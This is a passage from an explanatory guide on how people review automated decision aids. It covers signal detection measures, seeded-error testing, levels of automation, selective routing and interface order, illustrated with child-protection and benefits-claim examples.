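A reviewer may follow wrong outputs because she cannot recognise them, or because she is inclined to follow everything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out a signal from noise, separates the two. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply it to advice. Let *H* be the share of right outputs that a person follows and *F* the share of wrong outputs that she follows. The function *z* converts each share into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so that *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. Then:

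sensitivity *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

criterion *c* = −[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)] / 2

Sensitivity measures how well she tells right outputs from wrong ones, and is zero if she follows both equally often. The criterion, *c*, measures her general leaning. With *H* and *F* defined this way, it is negative if she tends to follow outputs and positive if she tends to refuse them.

The caseworker follows 150 of 160 right outputs and 32 of 40 wrong ones, so *d′* = 1.53 − 0.84 = 0.69 and *c* = −1.19. Much of the size of both values comes from cases where she already agreed with the machine. In the 60 cases where they disagreed, *H* is 0.75 and *F* is 0.60, so *d′* is only 0.42 and *c* is −0.46.

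Berger and colleagues analysed over 41,000 judgements from ten data sets, including skin-cancer diagnosis and the detection of fake videos. When people disagreed with the AI, they adopted its right answers 34 per cent of the time and its wrong ones 20 per cent of the time. Entering these rates in the formulas gives a *d′* of 0.43 and a *c* of +0.63, though both values are rough because the rates are averages over very different tasks. The people in these studies were about as good as the caseworker at telling good advice from bad, but they mostly rejected the advice, while she mostly accepted it.

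The next table holds *d′* at 1 and changes only *c*, for a machine that is right 90 per cent of the time.

| *c* | Right outputs followed | Wrong outputs followed | Wrong outputs caught | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 99.4% | 93.3% | 6.7% | 90.1% |
| −1 | 93.3% | 69.1% | 30.9% | 87.1% |
| 0 | 69.1% | 30.9% | 69.1% | 69.1% |

A manager who looked only at the share of errors caught would see it rise from 7 to 69 per cent and think the reviewer had improved, when she had only become more suspicious. If accuracy is all that matters, the reviewer should accept nearly all of the machine's outputs. Even with the best possible criterion, a reviewer with this sensitivity can raise accuracy only from the machine's 90 per cent to about 90.1 per cent.

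The ranking changes when one kind of error does more harm than the other. Suppose that following a wrong output does ten times the harm of rejecting a right one. In 1,000 cases, the reviewer with *c* = −2 then causes about 939 units of harm, the one with *c* = −1 about 751, and the one with *c* = 0, who is the least accurate, about 586. Offices cannot count on staff to find the right criterion on their own. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (2020) reviews many experiments in which people moved their criterion in the right direction when the consequences of errors or the base rates changed, but not far enough.

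Calculating sensitivity also changes how some published results look. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, first alone and then with an AI's advice. When the advice came without explanations, relative self-reliance was 71.9 per cent, which the researchers took as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But participants mostly kept their first answers whether the advice was right or wrong. When the advice contradicted their first answer, they followed it in 28.1 per cent of cases where it was wrong and 29.6 per cent where it was right, which makes *d′* about 0.04.

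For a second group, the AI highlighted the words behind its verdict. They followed 38.9 per cent of the right advice and 30.6 per cent of the wrong, a *d′* of about 0.23. This looks better, but each of the four percentages has a standard error of about three points, too much to be confident that people's discrimination improved. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, which reports a 2026 experiment, gives similar reason for caution. Explanations raised the overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but the gain came from people following the AI more often. They correctly overrode wrong advice 37.7 per cent of the time with explanations and 40.0 per cent without.

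### Running the test

The test participants should be people who will do the job, including some who are new to it and some who are tired of it. Published experiments are a poor guide here because 20 of the 22 that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used lay participants, and seven used a simulated AI. Crowd workers don't have a caseload or a manager, and they don't remember an earlier family for whom the score was wrong.

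Most test cases should come from the office's ordinary work, in roughly their usual proportions, with extra cases of rare but dangerous kinds that the testers analyse separately. The test also needs correct answers, which can come from closed files with known outcomes or from a panel of experienced staff working without the machine. However, an outcome may partly reflect what the office did, and a panel may share the staff's blind spots. Some aims have no agreed answer. Langer and colleagues give the example of fairness, which has several definitions that no system can satisfy together.

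The next step is to measure how well reviewers decide without the machine. Half the reviewers judge one set of files with the machine and another without it, and the other half do the reverse, so that neither easy files nor practice can explain a difference between aided and unaided decisions. A reviewer who sees the same file twice needs a long enough break in between to forget it.

The testers then plant errors in the machine's outputs. These should copy the mistakes the machine really makes, since an obvious error, such as a score of 20 for a family with an empty file, tests little more than whether the reviewer is paying attention. Some should be silent failures, such as a low score beside a worrying letter, to test for errors of omission. The test must also include correct outputs, because a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every planted error. The proportion of errors matters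 too. Schemmer's AI was 86 per cent accurate on its own, but the researchers chose the test reviews so that it was wrong on half of them. This yields plenty of data on errors, but in a longer test reviewers would notice how often the machine fails and become more suspicious than they will be at work.

In the test, reviewers should work at their usual pace, with the usual interruptions, and for long enough to get bored. Someone who catches an error in the first ten minutes of a quiet morning may miss a similar one at four o'clock with twelve files waiting.

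Two further measures, workload and situation awareness, help to explain the results. Testers can measure workload with NASA's Task Load Index, on which people rate mental, physical and time demands, effort, frustration and their own performance. A low workload rating may mean that the screen is well designed or that the reviewer has stopped reading. To measure situation awareness, testers can pause the test without warning, blank the screen and ask the reviewer who made the report, what has changed since the last visit and what the machine seems to have missed. This reveals more than asking her whether she felt well informed.

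An ordinary usability test should come first, with a handful of staff and an early sketch of the screen. The tester asks them to find the hospital record, enter a different answer and undo a mistake, and watches where they get stuck. This can reveal problems such as an override button that nobody can see. It doesn't show whether people use their own judgment, because a screen with one large "Confirm" button may still get excellent ratings for ease of use.

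### How much a small test can show

Suppose reviewers catch 24 of 30 seeded errors. The catch rate is 80 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval (by Wilson's method, which suits small samples) runs from about 63 to 90 per cent. The test therefore cannot distinguish a team that misses one error in ten from one that misses more than one in three. Even a perfect score is compatible with missing nearly one error in ten. If reviewers catch 240 of 300 errors, the interval narrows to about 75 to 84 per cent.

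These intervals assume that the 30 results are independent. If five reviewers each saw the same six errors, the results are not independent and the real uncertainty is larger. One very subtle error could account for five misses, and one careless reviewer could account for six.

Small tests can also fail to give a usable *d′*. If a reviewer follows all 30 right outputs, *H* is 1 and *z*(*H*) is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of whether people can tell AI teammates from human ones, uses a common correction that adds 0.5 to the count and 1 to the total. Here *H* becomes 30.5/31, or 0.984, and *z*(*H*) about 2.14. The result is usable but depends heavily on the correction, so testers should publish the raw counts beside it.

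An office that can seed only 30 errors should use them to look for large failures. If reviewers catch only six of the 30, the screen needs work, and that is clear without statistical analysis. To choose between two decent designs, the office should either collect hundreds of judgements or decide on other grounds.

### Finding out why reviewers miss errors

A low catch rate does not show what to fix. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions a person must meet to reliably reduce a system's risks, and each suggests something to check.

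The person needs *causal power*, meaning that her actions make a real difference. Testers can check this by entering an override and following it through to see whether the investigation stops or another department acts on the original score. She needs *epistemic access*, which is enough knowledge of the situation to recognise a risk and know what to do about it. Testers can check this with the situation-awareness questions and with logs of which documents she opened. She needs *self-control*, the ability to choose an action and carry it out, which requires attention as well as freedom. Sterz and colleagues give the example of watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles, which may be so dull that a normal person cannot help losing focus. If the catch rate collapses in the second hour, lost attention is the likely cause. Finally, she needs *fitting intentions*, meaning that she wants to reduce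 the risk. A caseworker who confirms high scores because nobody will blame her may meet the other three conditions but not this one.

The last condition is the hardest to test, because people behave well when they know they are being tested. Interviews may help, as may comparing a person's decisions in the test with their decisions at work. The conditions are based on philosophical and legal arguments and on psychology. Sterz and colleagues offer them as one possible account of effectiveness and set no pass mark. Someone who recognises half the wrong outputs has some epistemic access, but whether that is enough depends on how many errors the office can tolerate.

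### Checks in daily use

A test before launch cannot show what happens in the third year, so the office needs measures that it can take from ordinary work.

Time per case is the easiest measure to collect. If decisions that took six minutes in March take forty seconds in October, somebody should find out why. Staff may have become faster with practice, or the reports may have been easy. Long times are also weak evidence of careful review, because a file can stay open through lunch. If managers set a two-minute minimum, staff will keep each file open for two minutes whether or not they are reviewing it. More useful measures are whether reviewers slow down for difficult cases and whether they open the evidence before or after deciding.

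Override rates become informative when the office breaks them down by type of case. A caseworker who overrides 8 per cent of scores overall may override 30 per cent where the family has recently moved and the records are thin, and hardly any elsewhere, which suggests she is using judgement. A flat 8 per cent across every type is suspicious, and so is a rate that stays the same after an update makes the software worse. But a pattern may also come from prejudice, such as when she overrides low scores mainly for one ethnic group, so someone has to read a sample of the files. If the office sets a target for overrides, staff can meet it by rejecting scores at random. Outcomes are only a partial check, because if the caseworker closes a high-scoring case, the office may never learn what an investigation would have found.

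Repeated seeding comes closest to measuring what the office wants to know. Airport security services do this with software that inserts the image of a weapon into the X-ray of a real bag and afterwards shows the screener whether she caught it. Screeners then see weapons often enough to keep looking for them, and they get feedback that they almost never get from real bags.

Seeding can also go wrong. Staff may learn to recognise the fakes by a sign such as an odd file number, or warn each other. The catch rate then rises while real errors still get through. Frequent seeds may also make reviewers think the machine is less accurate than it is, so that they reject its outputs more readily. An office that plants a false "high" on a real family's file must be certain of removing it before anyone visits the family. Invented families or closed files are safer, though easier to spot. Staff should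 know that seeding takes place, even if they don't know when. If managers use the results to punish staff, they will give them a strong reason to beat the test.

### What counts as success

The caseworker in the worked example scores 79 per cent, much better than she would alone and slightly worse than the machine. Schemmer and colleagues would call this a failure, because they count reliance as appropriate only when the pair beats both the person and the machine, a standard their own participants also failed to meet. The argument for such a strict standard is that an office gains no accuracy by paying for a review if the machine would have done as well without it.

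But the standard may ask for something that nobody could do with the information available. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) therefore adds a benchmark: the best result that anyone could get by optimally combining what the person's first answers and the machine's outputs contain. In the worked example, the machine is right in 40 of the 60 disagreements. If the yes/no answers are all there is to go on, and disagreements in either direction are alike, the best rule is to side with the machine every time, which gives 80 per cent. To do better, the caseworker would have to know which 20 disagreements are the exceptions, perhaps because she is surer of her answer in those. More effort alone would not help her. (The gap between 158 and 160 right decisions is in any case far too small to distinguish from chance.)

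A more lenient standard requires only that people do no worse with the machine than without it. This protects against the danger that a wrong output will spoil a judgement that would have been sound. But the standard is very easy to meet. A caseworker who accepted every output unread would pass, because she would score 80 per cent, compared with 70 per cent unaided.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) judges oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. It describes three increasingly demanding ways to achieve this: taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, and *synergy*, in which the person relies on the system appropriately, up to the point where the two together outperform either alone. By this standard, the caseworker could still be worth employing without achieving synergy, if the errors she corrected were more harmful than those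 she introduced.

Which standard applies depends, as before, on whether the machine could lawfully decide alone. If a person must decide anyway, the aided person only has to do better than the unaided person, provided that *d′* is clearly above zero. Without that condition, a reviewer who clicked "Confirm" without reading would pass. A child-protection office might write down two requirements in advance. The first could be that reviewers catch enough of the seeded errors that leave a child in danger to keep the lower end of the interval for their catch rate above 60 per cent. The second could be that they reject no more than 5 per cent of right outputs. Catching 24 of 30 errors would just meet the first requirement. The caseworker in the worked example, who rejects 6.25 per cent of right outputs, would fail the second.

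## Divide the work between person and machine

Deciding takes several steps, and a designer can usually give some of them to software and leave the rest to a person. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, distinguish four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting on the choice. The degree of automation can differ at each stage, so a system may gather information fully automatically and leave the choice entirely to a person.

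For the choosing stage, researchers often use a list of ten levels of automation that Sheridan and Verplank drew up in 1978. Cummings and Guerlain reproduce a later version in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*. At level 1 the computer gives no help, and at level 4 it suggests one option. At level 5 it carries out that option if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person vetoes it in time. At level 10 it acts without regard to the person.

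Stages and levels together make up the *degree of automation*, which rises when the machine does more within a stage or takes on a later one. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* illustrates this with alarms. An alarm that names the problem has a higher degree than a general warning, and a system that also advises a response has a higher degree still. But some designs cannot be clearly ranked against each other, such as a machine that does all the analysis but leaves the choice to a person and one that analyses little and suggests an action.

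Parasuraman and colleagues want designers to choose how to divide the work mainly by the effects on people. Parasuraman's *Designing automation for human use*, from the same year, lists four such effects: mental workload, situation awareness, complacency and loss of skill. Secondary criteria include the machine's reliability and the risks that follow from a decision.

### Four designs for one benefits claim

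Suppose a cleaner claims help with her rent. She earns £900 every four weeks and is paid twice in May, on the 2nd and the 30th. The office helps only people who earn less than £1,400 a month, but its rules let an officer average uneven wages over the year. Her average is £975 a month, so she should get the money. Each design in the table automates one more stage than the one above it.

| Stages the machine performs | What the officer receives | What is left for the officer |
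|---|---|---|
| Acquiring | Her form, payslips and tenancy agreement in one file | Working out her income, deciding, and making the payment |
| Acquiring and analysing | The same file, with a note that her May income was £1,800, twice the usual amount | Finding out why, deciding, and making the payment |
| Acquiring, analysing and choosing | "Refuse: income over limit" | Judging whether the refusal is right |
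| All four | Her name among 60 refusals that go out at five o'clock unless someone stops them | Noticing that one of the 60 is wrong |

In the first design, the officer is slow and may make mistakes in his sums, but he handles the payslips himself and has a good chance of seeing the two dates. In the second, the software does the sum and points out something odd, which he has to explain before he can decide. The third gives him an answer instead, and the doubled income now looks like a reason to refuse. He can still open the payslips, but he can finish without them. In the fourth, he has to pick out her claim before he can doubt the refusal. Cummings and Mitchell studied operators supervising several unmanned aircraft and found signs of automation bias among those with this last kind of support, known as management by exception.

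Automating only the first stage can also do harm. If the software fetches monthly totals instead of payslips, the officer's file won't show the dates, and he will probably refuse the claim even after a careful review.

Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke, in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, argue that designers often build the third arrangement when they mean to build the second. The designers intend to support an officer's thinking, but their software does the analysis separately and gives him a conclusion, so he has to reason backwards from it. Having him record his own answer first may make him think harder, but he still has to reconcile two separate analyses. Holmberg and colleagues draw on examples and earlier studies and did not run an experiment, but their distinction is useful for assessing a design on paper. If the officer could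 complete his part without looking at any evidence, the machine is in practice making the choice.

### What happens as the machine does more

In a 2014 meta-analysis, Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so the team ranked the conditions within each one and calculated Kendall's τ, a correlation between rankings. τ is +1 if every increase in automation goes with a higher score, −1 if every increase goes with a lower one, and near 0 if there is no consistent relation.

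| Measure | Experiments | Average τ with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rate it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation generally helped while the machine worked. When it failed and people had to take over, those who had relied on more automation generally did worse. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend this pattern in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, calling it the "lumberjack effect" after the idea that taller trees fall harder. The results for workload and situation awareness are less consistent. Two of the 12 workload experiments found that more automation increased workload, and the average effect fell just short of statistical significance. Of the 11 experiments on situation awareness,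 five found that it fell with more automation, four found no difference and two found that it rose.

A benefits office's software seldom breaks down completely. More often it keeps running and produces a wrong answer. The meta-analysis counted following a wrong answer as a sign of lost situation awareness, so the −0.29 is more relevant to such an office than the −0.34, though it is less certain.

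The trade-off was steepest in six experiments comparing machines that only supplied or analysed information with machines that also helped choose the action. In these, τ was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. Onnasch's team suggests that people understand a situation better when they choose the action themselves, much as they remember words better when they produce them than when they only read them. If so, the officer loses more between the second and third designs than between the first and second.

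The −0.90 figure warrants caution. Judging by the individual experiments' values, only two of the six can have contributed to it, and members of the same team ran both. The team also singled out this step after seeing the overall results. A separate flight experiment, *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), gives the idea some support. When a computer located and identified the target but the pilot kept control of firing, pilots responded faster on a monitoring task than under full automation.

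Onnasch's team also rejects the common advice to aim for a medium degree of automation, because it found no point up to which more automation brings benefits without drawbacks. It recommends keeping people involved in choosing and acting wherever the consequences would be serious if they could not take over.

### The dispute over levels

Researchers dispute whether the trade-off appears in real workplaces. All but four of the 18 experiments used students. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2019) tested expert operators on realistic tasks in a full-scope nuclear power plant simulator and did not find the predicted pattern. Wickens and colleagues replied that the study was not a proper test, and Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their conclusion in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020). One null result does not refute the meta-analysis,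 because a study can miss a real effect if it is too small or its measures are too coarse. But the result does make it unsafe to assume that the effect is the same size for experienced staff as for students.

David Kaber, who co-wrote four of the 18 experiments, later questioned how much the levels help designers. Jamieson and Skraaning largely agreed, writing that models based on how people process information may not describe what operators do in complex systems. In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) replied that designers could simplify the model for some purposes and elaborate it for others. Slides from NASA, for example, reduce the four stages to two: working out what is going on and deciding what to do.

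Another objection is that the levels encourage designers to think that more automation always means less human control. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, proposes treating automation and human control as two separate scales, so a design can score high on both. A surgical robot, for example, lets a surgeon make more precise cuts in organs that are hard to reach. Some devices rightly score high on only one scale. An airbag has to open before a person could react, and a piano should leave the playing to the pianist.

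Shneiderman also warns against too much automation and too much human control. Boeing's designers gave the 737 MAX an automatic control system that the manual did not describe and that pilots had no training in switching off. Unlimited human control is dangerous too, so aircraft have a lock that stops pilots from engaging reverse thrust until a landing gear sensor shows that the plane is on the ground.

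Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues go further and question dividing a job into parts and giving each to either the person or the machine. Their approach, coactive design, starts from how the two depend on each other while they work. Each should be able to observe what the other is doing, predict what it will do next and redirect it. Shneiderman shares their distrust of autonomy as a goal, but he rejects their view of the computer as a partner and wants designers to treat it as a tool.

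In the benefits office, software designed in the spirit of these critics might fetch the cleaner's records, calculate her income and recalculate it at once when the officer averages her wages over the year. The software would do much of the work, and the officer would still decide. But this is the second design in the table with better controls, and the model of 2000 already allows full automation at one stage and none at another. The critics are right to object to the ten levels when they are read as a single scale on which more automation always means less human control. Their case against the four stages is weaker. If the software chooses and the officer only approves, adding a second scale does not return the choice to him. Shneiderman supports his framework with examples rather than experiments, so it gives designers a goal but no measurement of what they would gain by reaching it.

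### Finding out what the person needs

The designer has to study the work to learn which facts the officer needs to decide the cleaner's claim, because neither side's framework shows them. A *task analysis* breaks a job into steps and records what starts each one, what information it requires and what can go wrong. "Check income" might be broken into finding the payslips, assigning each to a month, comparing the total with the limit, and averaging it if the wages are uneven. These steps show that the officer needs pay dates as well as totals.

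An observer can't see everything that people notice, infer and doubt as they work, so the analyst also needs *cognitive task analysis*. The analyst may ask an experienced officer to go through a claim that turned out differently from what she first expected, and to say at each point what she saw and what a beginner would have missed. The analyst may also ask her to think aloud over a file, which might reveal that she always looks at pay dates before amounts, a habit that isn't in any procedure. But people don't always know how they decide, as with the pilots who "remembered" cues that had never appeared. The analyst therefore shouldn't rely on interviews alone, and should compare what officers report with what they open and do.

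Cummings and Guerlain used a form of task analysis called the *decision ladder*, which the engineer Jens Rasmussen developed for industrial control. One side of the ladder shows the steps from first alert to understanding the situation, the top shows the weighing of options, and the other side shows the steps for carrying out the choice. The ladder also shows what a person knows after each step. Experts skip some steps, and so does anyone who accepts a machine's answer. Designers can therefore use the ladder to trace what the person will no longer know because of each piece of automation.

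One example was the Tactical Tomahawk, a new US Navy missile that an operator could redirect in flight. Up to 128 might be in the air when a new target appeared. Finding the ones with enough fuel and the right warhead would mean searching a long list by fixed rules, which suits a machine. Choosing the best of those is better left to the operator, who may have heard that another target is likely to appear soon, which the algorithm cannot take into account.

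Cummings and Guerlain tested whether the computer should recommend a missile anyway. They gave 64 students about 90 minutes of training and then two problems on paper, each with a grid of missiles and targets. In one problem, shaded circles showed the computer's ranking of the three possible missiles. For half the students, the briefing for that problem included intelligence that made the top-ranked missile the wrong choice.

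Students decided significantly faster with the circles, and they took no longer when the ranking was wrong. The circles did not significantly change their overall accuracy, but students using them made more mistakes when the ranking was wrong than when it was right (p = 0.024). This evidence is weaker than it looks because the problem with the wrong ranking also required students to use an extra piece of intelligence, so it may have been harder even without the circles. Also, different students saw the right and wrong rankings, but the statistical test is meant for paired answers. Still, the Navy's missiles cost about a million dollars each, and for their next prototype the researchers chose the cautious design, in which the computer would find all the missiles that could reach the target and the operator would choose among them without a recommendation.

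*Ecological interface design*, which Rasmussen developed with Kim Vicente, applies this kind of analysis to display design. The designer identifies the constraints that govern the work and displays them so that people can see when something violates them. In a process plant, these constraints are often physical laws. If more water flows into a tank than flows out, the level must rise, so a display that shows inflow, outflow and level together makes a faulty sensor easy to spot. An operator can use such a display in a situation that no procedure covers, because the constraint still holds.

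For the cleaner's claim, the screen could show each wage as a bar stretching over the four weeks in which she earned it. The two May paydays would then look like the ends of two ordinary periods of work, and nobody would mistake them for a pay rise. This approach is harder to apply in a benefits office than in a power station, however, because rules about who counts as a household member are not laws of nature and families often don't fit them. The evidence that good displays protect people when automation fails is also incomplete. According to NASA's slides, greater transparency can reduce the problems of a high degree of automation, but Onnasch's team found no effect of display quality across its 18 experiments. The team was reluctant to conclude that displays make no difference, because it had too few studies to detect an effect.

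### Sending only some cases to a person

The arrangements so far divide the work within a single claim. Selective review divides the claims between officers and the software, so the office needs a rule for *selective routing*, or deciding which claims go to an officer. Usually the software estimates how likely each of its answers is to be right, and an officer receives the claims for which that estimate is below a threshold.

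The weakness is that nobody reviews the mistakes the machine makes with high confidence. Suppose it assesses 1,000 claims and gets 100 wrong. The office sends the 200 least certain to officers, and these contain 60 of the errors. The other 800 contain 40, so the machine is right on 95 per cent of the claims it settles alone. Even if the officers made no mistakes, final accuracy would be only 96 per cent. Suppose, more realistically, that they correct half of the 60 errors and wrongly change 5 per cent of the 140 right answers. They then remove 30 errors and add seven. That leaves 77 errors, more than half of them in claims that no officer saw.

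Software can also be wrong with high confidence, because it calculates its confidence from the data it has, even when those data are wrong or incomplete. It may report 99 per cent confidence that £1,800 exceeds £1,400, and so refuse the cleaner without an officer ever seeing her payslips. The faulty zeros in Allegheny County were a similar problem, since a query that wrongly returns nothing can look exactly like a family with no history. If the routing rule sends cases to a person only when the software's confidence is low, someone who could recognise these errors won't see them.

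Letting the machine settle fewer claims alone reduces the problem but gives the officers more work. The office can also route claims by features other than confidence, such as sending an officer every claim that has irregular pay or a missing record, or on which two differently built models disagree. Or it can let the machine approve claims but never refuse them. This protects the cleaner, though a wrong approval can also hurt a claimant if the office later demands the money back.

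These rules don't catch kinds of error that nobody has anticipated, so officers should also review a random sample of the confident decisions, without seeing the machine's answer first. If they check 50 of the 800, they will find 2.5 errors on average and have only about a 7 per cent chance of finding none. Rare causes take longer to find. If eight of the 40 errors come from misread four-weekly pay, officers have about a 60 per cent chance of missing all eight. If the same fault recurs in every batch of claims and they check a sample from each, the chance of missing it six times in a row is only about 4 per cent.

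The sample does little for claimants outside it. Errors in their cases stand until the office finds the cause and reopens old claims. Complaints will reveal some of these errors sooner, but mostly wrong refusals, because people who are paid by mistake have less reason to complain.

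## Choose what the person sees, and in what order

Once a claim reaches an officer, his chance of catching a mistake depends on what he can see. If his screen shows only "Income £1,800, limit £1,400, refuse" for the cleaner's claim, he cannot discover that she is paid every four weeks, because the software based both this summary and its recommendation on the same monthly total. He needs information that did not pass through the software, such as her payslips or a phone call to her.

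### Facts from outside the machine

A fact can expose a wrong output only if it tends to look different when the output is wrong. Suppose 100 of 1,000 refusals are wrong. The summary shows an income over the limit in all 1,000, so reading it leaves the chance of a mistake at 10 per cent. Pay dates are more useful. If two paydays fall in one month in 60 of the wrong refusals and in 18 of the 900 right ones, a double payday raises the chance of a mistake to 60/78, or 77 per cent. Without one, the chance falls to about 4 per cent.

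The source must also be independent. If the office's second database copies its income figures from the first, the two will match even when the figures are wrong.

Access to a separate source of information can help people catch an AI's mistakes. In a trial reported in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), an AI system told a doctor that a patient had a fever. The doctor had the case notes, which gave a temperature of 99.6°F, below the usual threshold of 100.4°F, and pointed out the mistake. A doctor who had only the AI's summary would have had no reason to object.

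People can have the evidence in front of them and still not use it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognised and suggested substitutes, with figures for flavour and carbohydrate. Whenever it was wrong, it had failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate, so it recommended replacing something else. The list didn't show that anything was missing, so people could catch the error only by checking the photograph. They found the right ingredient in 49 per cent of these cases without the AI, but in only 8 per cent when its suggestion appeared beside the photograph.

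### What ranking and filtering hide

A child-protection file may hold 40 documents, so software often picks out the five most relevant to the score. If the same model calculates the score and ranks the documents, one error can affect both. A model that gives too little weight to a teacher's letter of concern in the score will probably also rank the letter low. The caseworker is then least likely to see the document that would correct the score, and nothing on the screen shows that it is missing. The designer can reduce this risk by showing how many documents the software left out, letting the caseworker sort the documents by date, and always including the newest ones however the model ranks them.

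Marking only some items has a similar effect, even when people can see them all. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists look for 33 kinds of finding in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. The screen showed the AI's confidence in each finding and put a red triangle beside those at 60 per cent or more. Radiologists who saw this display from the start reported 48 per cent of the findings with a confidence of 60 to 65 per cent, but only 20 per cent of those with a confidence of 55 to 59 per cent.

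Findings just above the line may really have been easier to see. A second group, who recorded their answers before seeing any triangles and hardly changed them afterwards, reported 40 per cent of those findings and 25 per cent of those just below the line. Their gap was 15 points, compared with 28 in the first group, which suggests that the triangle accounted for roughly 13 points. Whoever sets such a threshold partly decides what people will notice, and the people using the screen may not know that anyone has made that choice.

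### The effort of opening a source

If the payslips take a minute to open and change one decision in 50, an officer with 40 claims a day would spend 40 minutes opening them and on most days find one mistake or none. He will probably stop, like the medical students who looked up less information once they had a prescribing system. If the payslips are already open beside the recommendation and take five seconds to read, he spends just over three minutes a day on them.

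Checking a document takes mental effort as well as clicks. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that Louise David and colleagues at Radboud University analyzed more than 100 studies and found that people prefer to avoid mental effort across a wide range of tasks. An officer with three payslips open in front of him may still give up on working out which weeks each one covers. The designer should therefore make the comparison easy, for example by lining up the pay periods with the months.

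Appearance matters too. Morar (2018), in *Coping with Unreliable Automation*, tested interfaces for road-traffic control in which the automated advice was sometimes wrong. Participants adapted how they searched for information to the reliability of the advice, even when nobody told them how reliable it was. The availability of information and the effort needed to reach it did not fully explain whether they looked further, and the interface's appearance could have more influence. Reducing the clicks needed to reach the payslips may therefore achieve little if they are in a grey corner while "Refuse" appears in large red letters.

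### Four ways to order the steps

To counter anchoring, the designer can change what people see first. There are four common arrangements.

In a *machine-first* design, the output appears before the evidence or together with it. This design is quick, and a good output can point the person to something they would have missed, but the design doesn't protect against anchoring.

In a *person-first* design, the decision-maker records her own answer, sees the output, and then keeps or changes her answer. This lets her read the evidence before the output can influence her. If the output differs from her answer, she has a reason to ask why.

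With *delayed output*, people see the evidence immediately and the machine's answer after a pause. The designer hopes they will form a view while they wait, although they do not have to commit to one.

With *output on request*, the machine's answer stays hidden until the person asks for it. This makes the evidence easier to consult than the answer, reversing the usual arrangement. The design is also meant to avoid the resistance people sometimes show to unrequested advice.

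The last three are all forms of cognitive forcing. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports that a milder form, giving people only part of an explanation, reduced overreliance in two experiments, with 264 and 210 participants.

People can get around any of these designs. A caseworker in a hurry can enter "medium" as her first answer to every report, read her email during the pause, or request the output as soon as the file opens. With person-first designs, people may also cling to their first answer. Fogliato and colleagues compare reopening a finished case to returning to an interrupted task, which takes extra effort.

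### Two early experiments

Buçinca and colleagues tested all three forms of cognitive forcing in their experiment with meals. They analysed data from 199 online workers, who each used up to two of the designs, with 12 meals per design. The AI was wrong about three meals in each set of 12. The delayed design made people wait 30 seconds. The table shows how often people found the ingredient highest in carbohydrates.

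| | No AI | Output shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals on which the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Cognitive forcing reduced the share of wrong suggestions that people followed from 64 to 48 per cent. But they still did much worse than people with no AI on the meals where the AI was wrong, and their overall score barely changed. Forcing also made them less willing to follow good suggestions. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people found the ingredient about 67 per cent of the time with forcing and 72 per cent without it.

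The three forms of forcing did not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer one. When the AI was wrong, people tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least. When the researchers counted only answers that also chose the best substitute, forcing significantly improved performance on the AI's errors among people who enjoy demanding thought, but not among the others. In an office, forcing may therefore be most helpful to staff who already think hard about their cases, though even they may dislike it.

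That task was unfamiliar and had no consequences, so the X-ray study is a useful comparison. Its participants were specialists with a median of nine years' experience, doing something close to their normal work. Eleven saw the AI's output from the start, and eight recorded their own findings before seeing it. When the AI flagged a finding, the first group reported it 71 per cent of the time and the second group 65 per cent.

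The person-first group rarely changed their answers after seeing the AI's. They changed 70 of 10,560, and only about 5 per cent of those where they had disagreed with the AI. They found the AI useful for 17 per cent of the images, compared with 36 per cent in the machine-first group, though in such a small study this gap could be due to chance. Answering first protected people's judgement from the AI's influence, but it may have led them to ignore advice that would have helped. The AI got about 94 per cent of findings right, compared with about 91 per cent for the machine-first group and about 90 per cent for the person-first group.

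### Three later trials

Everett and colleagues tested the effect of order with an AI system that could discuss a case. They gave 70 US doctors written descriptions of up to six patients and a version of GPT-4 instructed to work with clinicians. The doctors had to suggest possible diagnoses with evidence for and against each, choose the most likely and propose next steps. One group saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other group first answered using conventional resources, such as medical websites, then showed the AI their answers and revised them.

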